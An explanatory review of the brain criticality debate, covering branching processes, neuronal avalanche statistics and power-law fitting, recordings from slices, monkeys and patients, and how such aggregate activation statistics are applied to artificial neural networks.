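# What the brain criticality debate teaches about activation statistics in large neural networks

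## Critical points, neuronal avalanches and activation statistics

The criticality hypothesis is that healthy brain networks operate at or near a critical point and compute better as a result. A critical point is the parameter value at which a large system passes continuously from one phase of collective behaviour to another, as when iron loses its magnetism as it heats up. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, trace the idea to a 1994 proposal by Dunkelmann and Radons. Experimental support came in 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in rat cortex whose sizes roughly followed a power law. Thousands of studies have referred to that work, but Wilting and Priesemann still called the experimental results contradictory.

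Since 2025, several groups have taken the same measurements on artificial neural networks. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) compared 80 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were closer to criticality. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) applied the equations for neural bursts to cascades in deep networks. In both neuroscience and deep learning, most of the evidence consists of statistics pooled over many units. How much researchers can learn about a computation from these statistics depends on some statistical physics and on several choices they make before measuring.

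### Phase transitions and scale invariance

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet, called a spin, and neighbouring spins tend to line up. Heat disrupts this alignment. Above a critical temperature, the spins point in all directions and the iron as a whole has no magnetisation. Below it, the spins begin to align in a common direction, and the magnetisation grows from zero as the iron cools. *Colloquium* (Muñoz, 2017), a review of criticality in living systems, treats this as the standard case. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Magnetisation is the order parameter, which measures the degree of order. Physicists call the transition continuous because the order parameter rises from zero without a jump.

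At the critical temperature, spins become correlated across the whole sample. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes the pattern as clusters of aligned spins inside other clusters. The response to a weak outside field, called the susceptibility, becomes very large, and the system takes a very long time to recover from a disturbance. These quantities become infinite only in an infinitely large system, so in a finite one researchers look for their peak and treat it as a stand-in for the critical point.

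Clusters inside clusters have no typical size, a property called scale invariance. Statistically, this property appears as a power law, a distribution in which the probability of size s is P(s) = A·s^(−α), with a fixed exponent α. Multiplying every size by a constant Λ only rescales the probabilities by a constant factor, since P(Λs) = Λ^(−α)·P(s). With α = 3/2, a burst ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, whether the sizes are 10 and 100 or 1,000 and 10,000. In an exponential distribution, the drop depends on the starting size. If the typical size is 10, going from 1 to 10 makes a burst 2.5 times rarer, while going from 10 to 100 makes it about 8,000 times rarer.

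Criticality implies scale invariance, but the converse does not hold. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) complain in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that researchers often conflate the two. A power law is not enough to infer a critical point, because other processes, including the ordinary random walk, also produce power laws.

### The branching process

The usual model of spreading neural activity is the branching process. One active unit activates a random number of others in the next time step, and each of those does the same in the step after. The average number of units that each one activates is the branching parameter, m. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (Beggs, 2022) describes three regimes. Activity dies out when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1, and the process is critical when m equals 1.

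Starting from one active unit, the expected number of active units after t steps is m^t. Adding up all the steps gives the mean total activity, 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1.

If activity is above its average at some moment, the expected excess shrinks to a fraction m of its previous value at each step. The correlation between activity now and activity k steps later is therefore m^k, which decays exponentially with a memory time of −1/ln m steps.

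| m | Mean avalanche size | Memory time (steps) | Size at which the power law breaks off (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.5 | 10,000 |

At m = 1 every avalanche eventually ends, but the mean size is infinite. Sizes follow s^(−3/2) and durations follow d^(−2). Just below m = 1, sizes follow the same power law up to a cutoff, beyond which their frequency drops faster. The last column of the table uses the formula in *Critical Scaling and Metabolic Regulation in a Ginzburg--Landau Theory of Cognitive Dynamics* (2026), in which the cutoff grows as 1/(1 − m)². A process at m = 0.98 is therefore not critical, but its sizes can nearly follow a power law over three orders of magnitude. It would be hard to distinguish from a process at m = 1 in a recording with few avalanches larger than the cutoff of 2,500.

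To explain how m = 1 is a phase transition like the one in iron, Muñoz uses a close relative of the branching process, in which active sites fall silent at rate 1 and activate their neighbours at some rate r. In a large, fully connected network, the active fraction ρ changes at the rate (r − 1)ρ − rρ². When r is below 1, the only steady state is silence, which physicists call the absorbing phase. When r is above 1, activity sustains itself at the level 1 − 1/r, which is 9% of sites at r = 1.1 and half of them at r = 2. The active fraction rises from zero without a jump, so it corresponds to the magnetisation, and r corresponds to the temperature.

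The value of m also depends on the width of the time bins. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) gives the relation as m = exp(−Δt/T), where Δt is the bin width and T is the memory time. Doubling the bin width lowers an m of 0.98 to 0.96, even though the network has not changed. Values of m from different studies can be compared only after converting them to memory times or to a common bin width.

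Real networks differ from the bare model in at least two ways. First, they receive constant input, so one avalanche can begin before the last has ended. With h new activations arriving from outside at each step, the average activity settles at h/(1 − m). An example in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016) has m = 0.9 and a mean activity of 100, which requires ten outside activations per step. Second, two active units may set off the same third unit, which then fires once. *Description of spreading dynamics by microscopic network models and macroscopic branching processes* (2019) calls this coalescence and warns that it can make a network differ from its branching-process description.

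### From a recording to an avalanche

A neuronal avalanche is a run of active time bins with a silent bin on either side. To find one, a researcher has to choose a bin width and a threshold above which a signal counts as an event. The invented recording below has three sensors and ten bins. The values are signal strengths in standard deviations, and the threshold is 2.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
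|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sensor B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sensor C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Events | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are two avalanches. The first fills bins 3 to 5 and contains 6 events, so it has duration 3 and size 6. The second fills bins 7 and 8, with duration 2 and size 2.

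If the threshold is lowered to 1, sensor C's activity fills the gap in bin 6, and the two avalanches become one of duration 6 and size 11. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves two small avalanches, of sizes 2 and 1. Keeping the threshold at 2 but doubling the bin width merges the silent bin with its neighbour, which leaves a single avalanche of size 8. Marshall, Timme and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Power Laws, Shape Collapses, and Neural Complexity*, describe the same effect in real data, where wide bins join separate avalanches and narrow ones split them. They suggest the average interval between spikes as a reasonable bin width, but nobody knows the right width for living tissue. Sipling and colleagues point out that published exponents often change with both the threshold and the bin width.

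### Three exponents and a shape

With enough avalanches, a researcher can fit three exponents. The exponent τ_s describes the distribution of sizes, P(s) ~ s^(−τ_s), and τ_d describes the distribution of durations, P(d) ~ d^(−τ_d). The exponent γ describes how mean size grows with duration, ⟨s⟩ ~ d^γ.

These three are not free to take any values. Suppose an avalanche of duration d has a size of about d^γ. Then a narrow range of durations and the matching range of sizes contain the same avalanches, so P(d)·Δd = P(s)·Δs. Putting s = d^γ into this gives d^(−τ_d) = d^(−γτ_s)·d^(γ−1), and comparing the powers gives the exponent relation:

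γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1)

For the critical branching process the right-hand side is (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2, which matches its γ. Experimenters have used this relation to test for criticality in slice cultures, zebrafish, turtles, rodents, monkeys and humans, and Beggs counts it among the signatures that go beyond a power law alone. The derivation assumes two power laws and a tight link between size and duration, but it doesn't assume a critical point. Sipling and colleagues therefore object that any scale-invariant system will satisfy the relation. A random walk, for example, satisfies it with τ_s = 4/3, τ_d = 3/2 and γ = 3/2. If the exponents are well measured, failing the test is evidence against criticality, but passing it doesn't show whether criticality produced the power laws.

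Shape collapse uses more of the data. Researchers average the number of events at each moment across all avalanches of one duration d, which gives a profile that often resembles an inverted parabola. They repeat this for several durations, then divide each profile's time axis by d and its height by d^(γ−1). If large avalanches are scaled-up copies of small ones, all the profiles fall on a single curve. If long avalanches were flatter in form than short ones, no such rescaling would make their profiles match. Beggs regards the collapse as stronger evidence than a power law because it requires whole curves to match, while a power law gives only a slope.

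The collapse also gives a second estimate of γ. Marshall and colleagues compared the two estimates on a simulated lattice of 100 neurons, in which each spike had a 26% chance of setting off each of four neighbours, so m was about 1.04 before accounting for collisions. The fit of size against duration gave 1.503 and the collapse gave 1.498. However, they could not devise a measure for deciding whether a dataset collapses at all. Their software finds the best rescaling, and the user judges from the plot whether the data collapse.

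### The Lyapunov exponent and the edge of chaos

Avalanches concern the amount of activity in a network. Another line of work compares two runs of the same network, started from slightly different states. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the mean rate at which the gap between the runs grows or shrinks per step, so that after t steps it has changed by a factor of e^(λt). Over 50 steps, a difference grows about 148-fold at λ = 0.1 and shrinks to 0.7% of its initial size at λ = −0.1. The edge of chaos is the boundary at λ = 0 between the ordered regime, where small differences shrink, and the chaotic regime, where they grow. This boundary is attractive for computation because a network deep in the ordered regime maps different inputs to the same output, and one deep in the chaotic regime maps near-identical inputs to unrelated outputs.

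Avalanche criticality (m = 1) and the edge of chaos (λ = 0) are distinct conditions, because a network may keep its total activity steady while small differences in which units are active grow without limit. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) explains the distinction using modes, the independent patterns into which a network's activity decomposes. In avalanche criticality, the mode for overall activity is about to lose stability while the rest stay stable. At the edge of chaos, many modes can be near instability without large swings in total activity. A network can meet both conditions, but in some simulations it meets only one. *Is cortical criticality unique?* (2016) reports a recurrent spiking model with critical avalanches away from the edge of chaos. Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), in *Robust transformations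 of firing patterns for neural networks*, then varied the connection strength across families of such networks. They found one avalanche critical point, and it did not coincide with the edge of chaos. A paper that measures λ and cites avalanche studies in support, or the reverse, therefore needs to argue that the two conditions coincide in the network it studies.

### What the hypothesis claims

In Beggs's wording, a network near a critical point optimises several information-processing functions at once, through collective interactions among its neurons. The hypothesis as people usually discuss it bundles four claims:

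- Bursts of neural activity have scale-free statistics.
- A nearby critical point is the cause.
- The brain regulates itself towards that point.
- Being there improves computation.

Someone can accept any of these and still doubt the next. Sipling and colleagues accept the power laws but dispute that they come from a critical point. Neurons draw on energy and chemical resources that recover slowly. In their account, this slow recovery gives the network a memory of its past activity, which can produce long-range correlations across a wide range of conditions, even when the network is not near a critical point. Wilting and Priesemann place the cortex in a "reverberating" state below the critical point.

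Self-organised criticality is a model from physics for the claim about regulation. In the standard example, grains of sand land slowly on a grid, and any site that holds too many topples, passing grains to its neighbours. The pile gains sand when it is quiet and loses sand over the edge when it is active, so it moves towards the critical point without anyone adjusting it. Muñoz notes that sand must be added vastly more slowly than it topples, and that toppling must conserve sand. Otherwise the system only fluctuates around the critical point.

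Beggs expects networks to compute best near the critical point because below it signals fade before they arrive, and above it they saturate the network. The quantities that should peak between these extremes include dynamic range (the span of input strengths that a network can tell apart), information transmission and information storage. Sipling and colleagues reply that the studies behind these claims mostly show good performance alongside scale-free avalanches, which doesn't establish that a critical point is responsible. They add that a brain may only need to perform adequately while using little energy.

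### Artificial networks and pooled numbers

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The function's output is the unit's activation. In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its previous state back in at every step. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

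Before training, the weights are random numbers, and the choice of their distribution is called the initialisation. A common scheme draws each weight from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units per layer, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the weighted sums from growing with the width of the layer. σ_w² is then a control parameter, like temperature in iron. Small values make signals fade from layer to layer, and large values make them grow. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent, which computes how the error on example data would respond to a change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

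An aggregate activation statistic is a number or distribution computed over many units and inputs at once, so it does not describe any single unit. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, give a typical example. They feed a batch of images through the network and measure how much each unit's activation varies from image to image. They average this spread over all the units in a layer, then divide the output layer's average by the input's. They call this ratio a branching parameter, and its critical value is 1. It differs from the m of a branching process because it is not based on counts of events and it spans the whole depth of the network. Their networks have nine hidden layers, so there are ten steps from input to output. If the average spread fell by 10% at each step, the ratio would be about 0.35. Their Lyapunov exponent also describes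 the whole network. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network stretches any small change in its input, divided by the number of layers.

The averaging discards a lot of information about individual units. A mean spread of 1 could come from a layer where every unit has a spread of 1, or from one where half the units have a spread of 2 and the other half never respond. Avalanche statistics discard even more. Shuffling the three values within each column of the recording above changes each sensor's history but not the size, duration or shape of any avalanche. These statistics therefore can't capture anything a network computes through which of its units are active.

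### What has to stand in for what

Carrying avalanche analysis over to artificial networks takes a series of substitutions, and different groups have made different ones.

Brain recordings track avalanches in clock time, whereas Ghavasieh and colleagues use layers as time steps. An avalanche starts at the input and continues through the layers for as long as the signal stays strong enough. Each unit therefore takes part only once per input, and the network's depth limits the duration. A network with nine hidden layers can yield durations from one to nine, which is far too narrow a range for testing a power law. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ren and Feng, 2026) instead uses tokens as time steps, in a recurrent network that reads film reviews of 500 tokens. This is closer to a brain recording because the same units are active repeatedly. But text has its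 own correlations, so some of the memory that the analysis finds may come from the reviews.

Artificial units produce continuous values rather than spikes, so researchers have to define events with a threshold. Ghavasieh and colleagues set it at the strength of the input signal and take the area above it as the avalanche's size. Ren and Feng rescale each unit by its own mean and standard deviation and count it as active when it is more than 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations from its mean. A unit that barely moves can therefore count as active as often as one that swings widely. The number of units also affects how often the whole network is silent. If units varied independently along a bell curve, then at a threshold of 2 a network of 8 units would be silent in about 69% of time steps, and one of 128 units in about 0.3%. Avalanches merge when there are few silent steps to separate them, so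 differences between small and large networks at the same threshold partly reflect the number of units.

The events in an avalanche need not be activations. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) defines avalanches on the gradient, the list of corrections that training applies to the weights, and counts the largest 10% of gradient components as active. These avalanches are a property of learning, so their exponents don't directly describe how a trained network processes an input.

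Cortical tissue and artificial networks also differ in what drives their activity. Cortical tissue in a dish is mostly quiet and starts its own bursts, and the original avalanche picture assumes that outside input is weak and rare. An artificial network of the kind described above, with its biases at zero, is inactive until an input arrives, which then typically disturbs much of the first layer at once. Ren and Feng therefore add an input term to their branching process at every token. Ghavasieh and colleagues liken the biases to spontaneous firing, since both activate units regardless of what the other units do, and they treat input strength as a further parameter with no clear counterpart in neuroscience. Constant driving by biases or input smooths out the transition, as an external magnetic field does in iron. The driven system is then quasi-critical, meaning that it has no exact critical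 point but responds most strongly in a region near where one would be.

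## Brain recordings: where power-law avalanches were found and where they were not

For their 2003 experiment, Beggs and Plenz kept slices of rat somatosensory cortex alive for about four weeks on a grid of 60 electrodes, spaced 0.2 mm apart. Each electrode recorded the local field potential (LFP), a slower voltage that mixes the currents of many nearby cells, rather than the spikes of single neurons. A sharp negative dip in the LFP usually means that a group of neurons close to the electrode has fired together, so Beggs and Plenz counted each dip of about three standard deviations as an event. They recorded seven cultures for a total of 70 hours and counted an average of 58,000 events per hour.

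Beggs and Plenz found a size exponent τ_s of 1.50 when they measured avalanche size by the number of active electrodes, and 1.49 when they used the summed voltage of the dips. The distribution of durations began with a slope near −2 and then dropped off exponentially. Both sizes and durations therefore matched the critical branching process. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching parameter directly, by comparing the number of active electrodes in the first two time bins of each avalanche. They got 1.04 ± 0.19 for avalanches that began at one electrode and 0.90 ± 0.19 for those that began at several. When they shifted the events at random by up to 4 milliseconds, the estimate fell to 0.7, so it depended on the precise timing of the activity.

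The size exponent depended on the bin width, with wider bins giving flatter slopes. Beggs and Plenz used the average interval between successive events anywhere on the array, which was about 4 milliseconds. The same bin width gave both an exponent of 1.5 and a branching parameter near 1. Both values had been predicted, so together they are better evidence than the exponent alone.

They then repeated the analysis with only 15 or 30 of the electrodes. Each time, the power law ended at the number of electrodes in use, so they inferred that it would continue indefinitely on an infinite array. That inference is too strong, because a cutoff that moves with the array shows only that any cutoff in the tissue itself lies beyond 60 electrodes. In a slightly subcritical network, that cutoff can be in the thousands.

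Fresh slices from adult rats gave a weaker result. They became active only with drugs, and although the exponent was 1.58, the fit covered only avalanches of one to eight electrodes. Beggs and Plenz attributed the early cutoff to the slicing, which had severed long-range connections.

### Awake monkeys and sleeping patients

A slice has no senses and no body, so it was unclear whether an intact brain would show the same pattern. Petermann, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2009), in *Spontaneous cortical activity in awake monkeys composed of neuronal avalanches*, recorded LFP dips from the cortex of awake rhesus monkeys. The two animals were resting in a chair, according to *First Direct Evidence* (2009), a news release from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Deeper dips coincided with more spikes and more synchrony in nearby neurons. The avalanches were scale-invariant in space and time,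 and they remained so when the researchers changed the threshold, which answers the worry that the result depends on the threshold chosen.

A conference poster from the same year, *Neuronal avalanches recorded in the awake and sleeping monkey* (2009), reported no power law in other monkey recordings. The presenters could still reproduce their data with a self-organised critical model, so they did not count the missing power law as evidence against criticality.

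The best human data came from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains for clinical reasons. Priesemann, Valderrama and colleagues (2013), in *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep*, analysed two nights of recordings from each of five patients, with up to 61 contacts per patient, most in the neocortex and a few in the hippocampus and amygdala. They counted only the largest deflections, setting a separate threshold for each contact so that all contacts had the same event rate, for example one event every four seconds. With time bins as wide as the average interval between events, the avalanche size exponent was 1.58, and a tenfold change in the event rate hardly affected it.

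The exponent depended heavily on the bin width. As Priesemann and colleagues widened the bins from 1/32 of the average interval between events to four times that interval, the exponent fell from about 3.1 to about 1.3. An avalanche ten times larger is about 1,260 times rarer at 3.1, but only about 20 times rarer at 1.3. The distribution looked like a power law at every width, which they took as a sign that the brain is near a critical point. However, the exponent's value means little unless there is a reason to prefer one width.

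Priesemann and colleagues also found that avalanches were largest in deep sleep, smaller in wakefulness and smallest in REM sleep, so these states can't all be exactly critical. To estimate how much the states might differ, they simulated a self-organised critical network of 15,625 units and recorded from 64 of them. Changing the connection strength by at most 0.6% was enough to produce similar shifts. Since the branching parameter was also a little below 1 at the standard bin width, they concluded that the human brain operates slightly below the critical point.

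Researchers have since reported avalanches using many other recording methods. *Repertoires of Spike Avalanches Are Modulated by Behavior and Novelty* lists voltage imaging in mice, and electroencephalography, magnetoencephalography and functional magnetic resonance imaging in humans. Most of these signals, like the LFP, pool the activity of many cells.

### How to fit and test a power law

Taking logarithms of P(s) = A·s^(−α) gives log P = log A − α·log s, so a plot of log P against log s is a straight line with slope −α. Early studies fitted a line to this plot by least squares and judged the fit by eye or by R², the share of variance that the line explained. Beggs and Plenz reported an average R² of 0.98.

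This is weak evidence because many curves look straight on log-log axes over one or two orders of magnitude. One example is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has mean −6 and standard deviation 4 in natural logarithms, the log-log slope changes only from −1.38 at size 1 to −1.63 at size 60. On a 60-electrode array, such a distribution could easily be mistaken for a power law with exponent 1.5. Least squares can also give a size that occurred twice the same weight as one that occurred ten thousand times, and it can't include sizes that never occurred, because zero has no logarithm.

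Maximum likelihood does without the plot. For sizes from 1 to N, the power law is P(s) = s^(−α)/Z(α), where Z(α) is the sum of k^(−α) over all sizes k from 1 to N and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-likelihood of n observed avalanches is

ln L(α) = −α·Σ ln s_i − n·ln Z(α)

and the estimate is the α that makes this largest. Each avalanche counts once, so the small ones dominate. With α = 1.5 and N = 60, about 42% of avalanches have size 1 and 75% have size 5 or less.

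Maximum likelihood gives a best-fitting α even for data that are nothing like a power law, so a researcher also needs a measure of misfit. The usual one is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D. It compares the share of avalanches at or below each size in the data with the share in the fitted model, and D is the largest difference across all sizes. If 70% of avalanches in the data have size 5 or less and the model predicts 75%, D is at least 0.05.

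Clauset and colleagues use D to test the power law. They draw many synthetic datasets from the fitted power law and fit each one again. The p-value is the fraction of these datasets with a larger D than the real data, and they rule out the power law if it is 0.1 or less. The outcome depends on the amount of data. A small dataset can pass because it is too noisy to reveal a deviation, while a very large one will fail even if the deviation is too small to matter. In Priesemann and colleagues' patients, a power law with a cutoff fitted the avalanches better than the alternatives did, yet it failed the test. Avalanches from their simulated network also failed, although the network was critical by construction. Failing the test on a large dataset is therefore poor evidence against criticality.

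A likelihood ratio test compares how well two candidate distributions fit the data. The log-likelihood of the alternative is subtracted from that of the power law, and a result clearly above zero favours the power law. The exponential is the obvious first alternative because uncorrelated events produce roughly exponential avalanche sizes. The log-normal is a harder test because it also allows for very large avalanches. The result is only relative, so the favoured distribution may still describe the data badly.

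### Sixteen datasets with the better tools

By 2011 critics had complained for some time that power laws were being identified by judging straight lines by eye. In *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) responded by applying the stricter methods to 16 sets of LFP recordings. Seven came from slice cultures, seven from anaesthetised rats with 27 to 31 electrodes, and two from awake monkeys with 32 and 91 electrodes. The 32-electrode recording lasted 43 minutes and apparently came from the study by Petermann and colleagues.

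Klaus and colleagues estimated the exponent by least squares, by minimising D and by maximum likelihood. All three methods gave values close to 1.5, with no significant difference between them. Least squares is a crude method, but it did not distort the exponent here, probably because each recording contained more than ten thousand avalanches.

The likelihood calculation assumes that avalanches are independent, but the sizes of successive avalanches were correlated, so Klaus and colleagues thinned the data, keeping only avalanches that were between 4 and 26 places apart. The power law fit better than the exponential in all 16 datasets. For the comparison with the log-normal, they gave the power law an exponential cutoff so that both candidates had two adjustable parameters. Judged by the likelihood ratio, the power law with the cutoff fit better than the log-normal in all 16 datasets, and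 significantly better in 12.

In these recordings, LFP avalanches follow a power law more closely than either of the two main alternatives over the sizes that Klaus and colleagues examined. But those sizes ran only from 1 to the number of electrodes, which is less than two orders of magnitude. All 16 datasets consisted of LFP dips, so the result was not tested on spikes.

### Spikes and field potentials from the same electrodes

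In *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings*, Dehghani, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2012) analysed avalanches in spikes and LFPs recorded simultaneously from three cats, three monkeys and two people with epilepsy, mostly with 96-electrode arrays. The recordings covered wakefulness, deep sleep and REM sleep, and the largest included 160 neurons. None of the animals was anaesthetised.

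Dehghani and colleagues objected to the range of sizes that Klaus and colleagues had used. If a power law holds only above some minimum size, a fit that starts at 1 gives the wrong exponent. An upper limit at the number of electrodes also discards avalanches that return to the same electrode, and the number discarded depends on the bin width and the brain region. Dehghani and colleagues instead chose the lower limit that gave the smallest D and set no upper limit. They also preferred the cumulative distribution, the share of avalanches larger than a given size. For a power law, this is also a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −(α − 1), and it is much less noisy for large avalanches.

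The spikes showed no clear power law in any species or state. Above the lower limit, the average exponents ranged from 2.8 to 4.6, and in one monkey's motor cortex they ranged from 2.5 to 5 depending on the bin width. When Dehghani and colleagues plotted the distributions with a logarithmic axis for probability only, they were close to straight lines, as exponentials would be. The sum of two exponentials fitted even better, but a curve with four free parameters can fit many shapes.

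The LFP dips came closer to a power law. On ordinary log-log axes, their distributions formed straight lines, as in the earlier monkey studies. On the cumulative plot, most of the lines curved, and only one monkey's data appeared to follow a power law over more than one order of magnitude.

As a control, Dehghani and colleagues repeated the analysis on the positive peaks of the LFP, which had no clear relation to the firing of nearby neurons. If the power law reflected activity spreading from neuron to neuron, the positive peaks should not have shown it, but they also gave straight lines on log-log axes. In the one subject the paper gives details for, negative and positive peaks each passed the Clauset test at six of eight bin widths with the middle threshold. The exponents differed, but the test alone could not distinguish peaks linked to spikes from other peaks.

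The paper's case against a power law in the spikes is less complete than its conclusion suggests. In 10 of the 17 spike datasets the average p-value was above 0.1, so the test often did not rule out a power law above the lower limit. Dehghani and colleagues rejected it mainly because the exponents were too steep and the range too narrow. But a power law with exponent 1.5 and a cutoff would also look steep if the lower limit were high, since most of the fitted range would then lie in the cutoff. Dehghani concedes in his own account of the study that raising the lower limit can improve the fit while discarding much of the distribution. The nearly exponential plots are stronger evidence against a power law than the steep exponents and narrow range.

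| Recording | Signal and number of channels | Bin width | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat slice cultures (Beggs and Plenz) | LFP, 60 electrodes | about 4 ms | 1.50 |
| Fresh rat slices (Beggs and Plenz) | LFP, 60 electrodes | about 4 ms | 1.58, over sizes 1 to 8 |
| Two awake monkeys (Klaus and colleagues) | LFP, 32 and 91 electrodes | 4 and 2 ms | near 1.5 |
| Five patients, awake and asleep (Priesemann and colleagues) | LFP, up to 61 depth contacts | 1/32 to 4 average intervals | 3.1 down to 1.3 |
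| Cats, monkeys and humans (Dehghani and colleagues) | spikes, up to 160 neurons | 1 to 15 ms | 2.8 to 4.6, above a lower limit |
| One awake subject (Dehghani and colleagues) | negative LFP peaks | 1 to 15 ms | 1.6 to 3.0, above a lower limit |

Dehghani and colleagues did not dispute the results from cultures, where other researchers had found scale-invariant avalanches with up to 512 electrodes. They offered several possible reasons for the conflict with the results from awake monkeys, including differences in brain region and cortical layer. One electrical event may also reach many electrodes at once and inflate the large avalanches.

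Not all later spike recordings matched theirs. Bellay, Klaus and colleagues (2015), in *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches*, imaged the firing of individual neurons in rats with a microscope and found scale-invariant avalanches as the animals woke from anaesthesia. *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* instead describes overlapping avalanches in which each spike triggers, on average, slightly less than one other.

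Part of the disagreement may come from the state of the animal. *Spontaneous cortical activity is transiently poised close to criticality* reports signs of criticality in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and awake monkeys when neurons fired in synchrony, and subcritical activity when they did not. A 2019 study of anaesthetised rats by Fontenele and colleagues found signs of criticality specifically at a moderate level of synchrony (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Pooling hours of recordings across such states averages over different distributions.

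### 143 datasets and the width of a time bin

Yu (2022) observed in *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that there was still no standard protocol for these analyses almost twenty years after the first experiment. Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew's 2025 meta-analysis, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, covers 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Shew said he believed their wider survey of more than 300 studies included all of the earlier work.

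Hengen and Shew argue that healthy brains regulate themselves towards criticality. They attribute the long controversy to one simple methodological choice, apparently the width of the time bins, which has no bearing on the underlying dynamics. In the interview, Middlebrooks stressed that bins must be wide enough to capture sufficient activity, and that the millisecond bins that suit the study of a lever press are too narrow.

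Bin width could explain much of the disagreement over exponents. Changing it moved the exponent from 3.1 to 1.3 in the recordings of Priesemann and colleagues, a range that includes most of the disputed values. Dehghani and colleagues stopped at 15 milliseconds because at 16 their cat recording with 160 neurons had no silent bins left to separate avalanches. To use wider bins, researchers must also set a threshold on the summed activity and treat everything below it as silence. *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality* takes this approach with 17 half-hour recordings from five awake mice. With wider bins and a suitable threshold, the exponent γ, which relates mean avalanche size to duration, was 2, as in the critical branching process.

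Hengen and Shew may be right that narrow bins hide criticality, but finding an exponent of 1.5 with wider bins doesn't by itself show that a network is critical. If the exponent falls steadily from 3.1 to 1.3 as the bins widen, it must pass through 1.5 at some width regardless. That value is evidence of criticality only if the researcher had a reason to choose the width beforehand, or if other predicted values appear at the same width, as the branching parameter did in 2003.

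Behaviour can also affect whether brain activity looks critical. Hengen told Middlebrooks that a rat pressing a lever for the 25,000th time does not look critical, because its brain activity repeats on a fixed scale, and that it returns to criticality once it walks away. Yu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Maintained avalanche dynamics during task-induced changes of neuronal activity in nonhuman primates*, also saw scale invariance weaken in monkeys performing motor and cognitive tasks, but they recovered it by adjusting the bin width to the changing rate of activity. They concluded that the avalanche dynamics had persisted throughout and that the apparent change came from using fixed bins, whereas Hengen treats the departure from criticality during a task as real. Neither explanation covers all of Dehghani and colleagues' results, since their cats and human patients were resting or asleep.

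More recordings of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, because there is no independent measure of how far any of these brains was from a critical point. The nearly exponential distributions of spike avalanches might mean that the cortex is not critical, or that 160 neurons are too few to show that it is. The power laws in the LFP might come from a critical network, or from electrodes that pick up overlapping signals. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to record in the same way from a network whose distance from the critical point they have set themselves.

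## Sampling studies: what partial and overlapping measurement does to the statistics

Sampling studies simulate a network with a chosen branching parameter and compare its true state with what a recording would show. They examine two separate problems with brain recordings. Spike recordings subsample the network, picking up only perhaps a hundred neurons, which tends to break avalanches apart. Field potential recordings coarse-sample it, because each electrode mixes the activity of many neurons and neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same ones. This overlap tends to join separate avalanches.

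### How a large avalanche breaks into small ones

Suppose an avalanche lasts 50 time steps with 20 neurons active at each step, which makes 1,000 events. An experimenter who records a random 1% of the neurons sees about ten of these events. Each step has a 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, chance of containing a recorded event, so about nine of the 50 steps look active and the rest look silent. If bins are one step wide, the recording shows several avalanches of size 1 or 2 instead of one large one. If bins are ten steps wide, each has an 87% chance of containing a recorded event, and most of the pieces rejoin.

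Priesemann, Munk and Wibral (2009), in *Subsampling effects in neuronal avalanche distributions recorded in vivo*, showed how misleading subsampling can be. They simulated three self-organised critical models on a grid of 50 by 50 sites: the sandpile, a variant that sends grains to random sites instead of neighbours, and a forest-fire model. They read out only 14 to 16 sites, arranged like the electrodes in their monkey experiments. Although all three models were critical, none of the subsampled distributions followed a power law, and the estimated branching parameters were below 1. Field potentials from three macaques doing a memory task showed no power law either, and only the sandpile model resembled them. This resemblance is weak evidence that the monkeys' brains were critical, but the simulations show that a missing power law in a recording from 16 electrodes is poor evidence against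 criticality.

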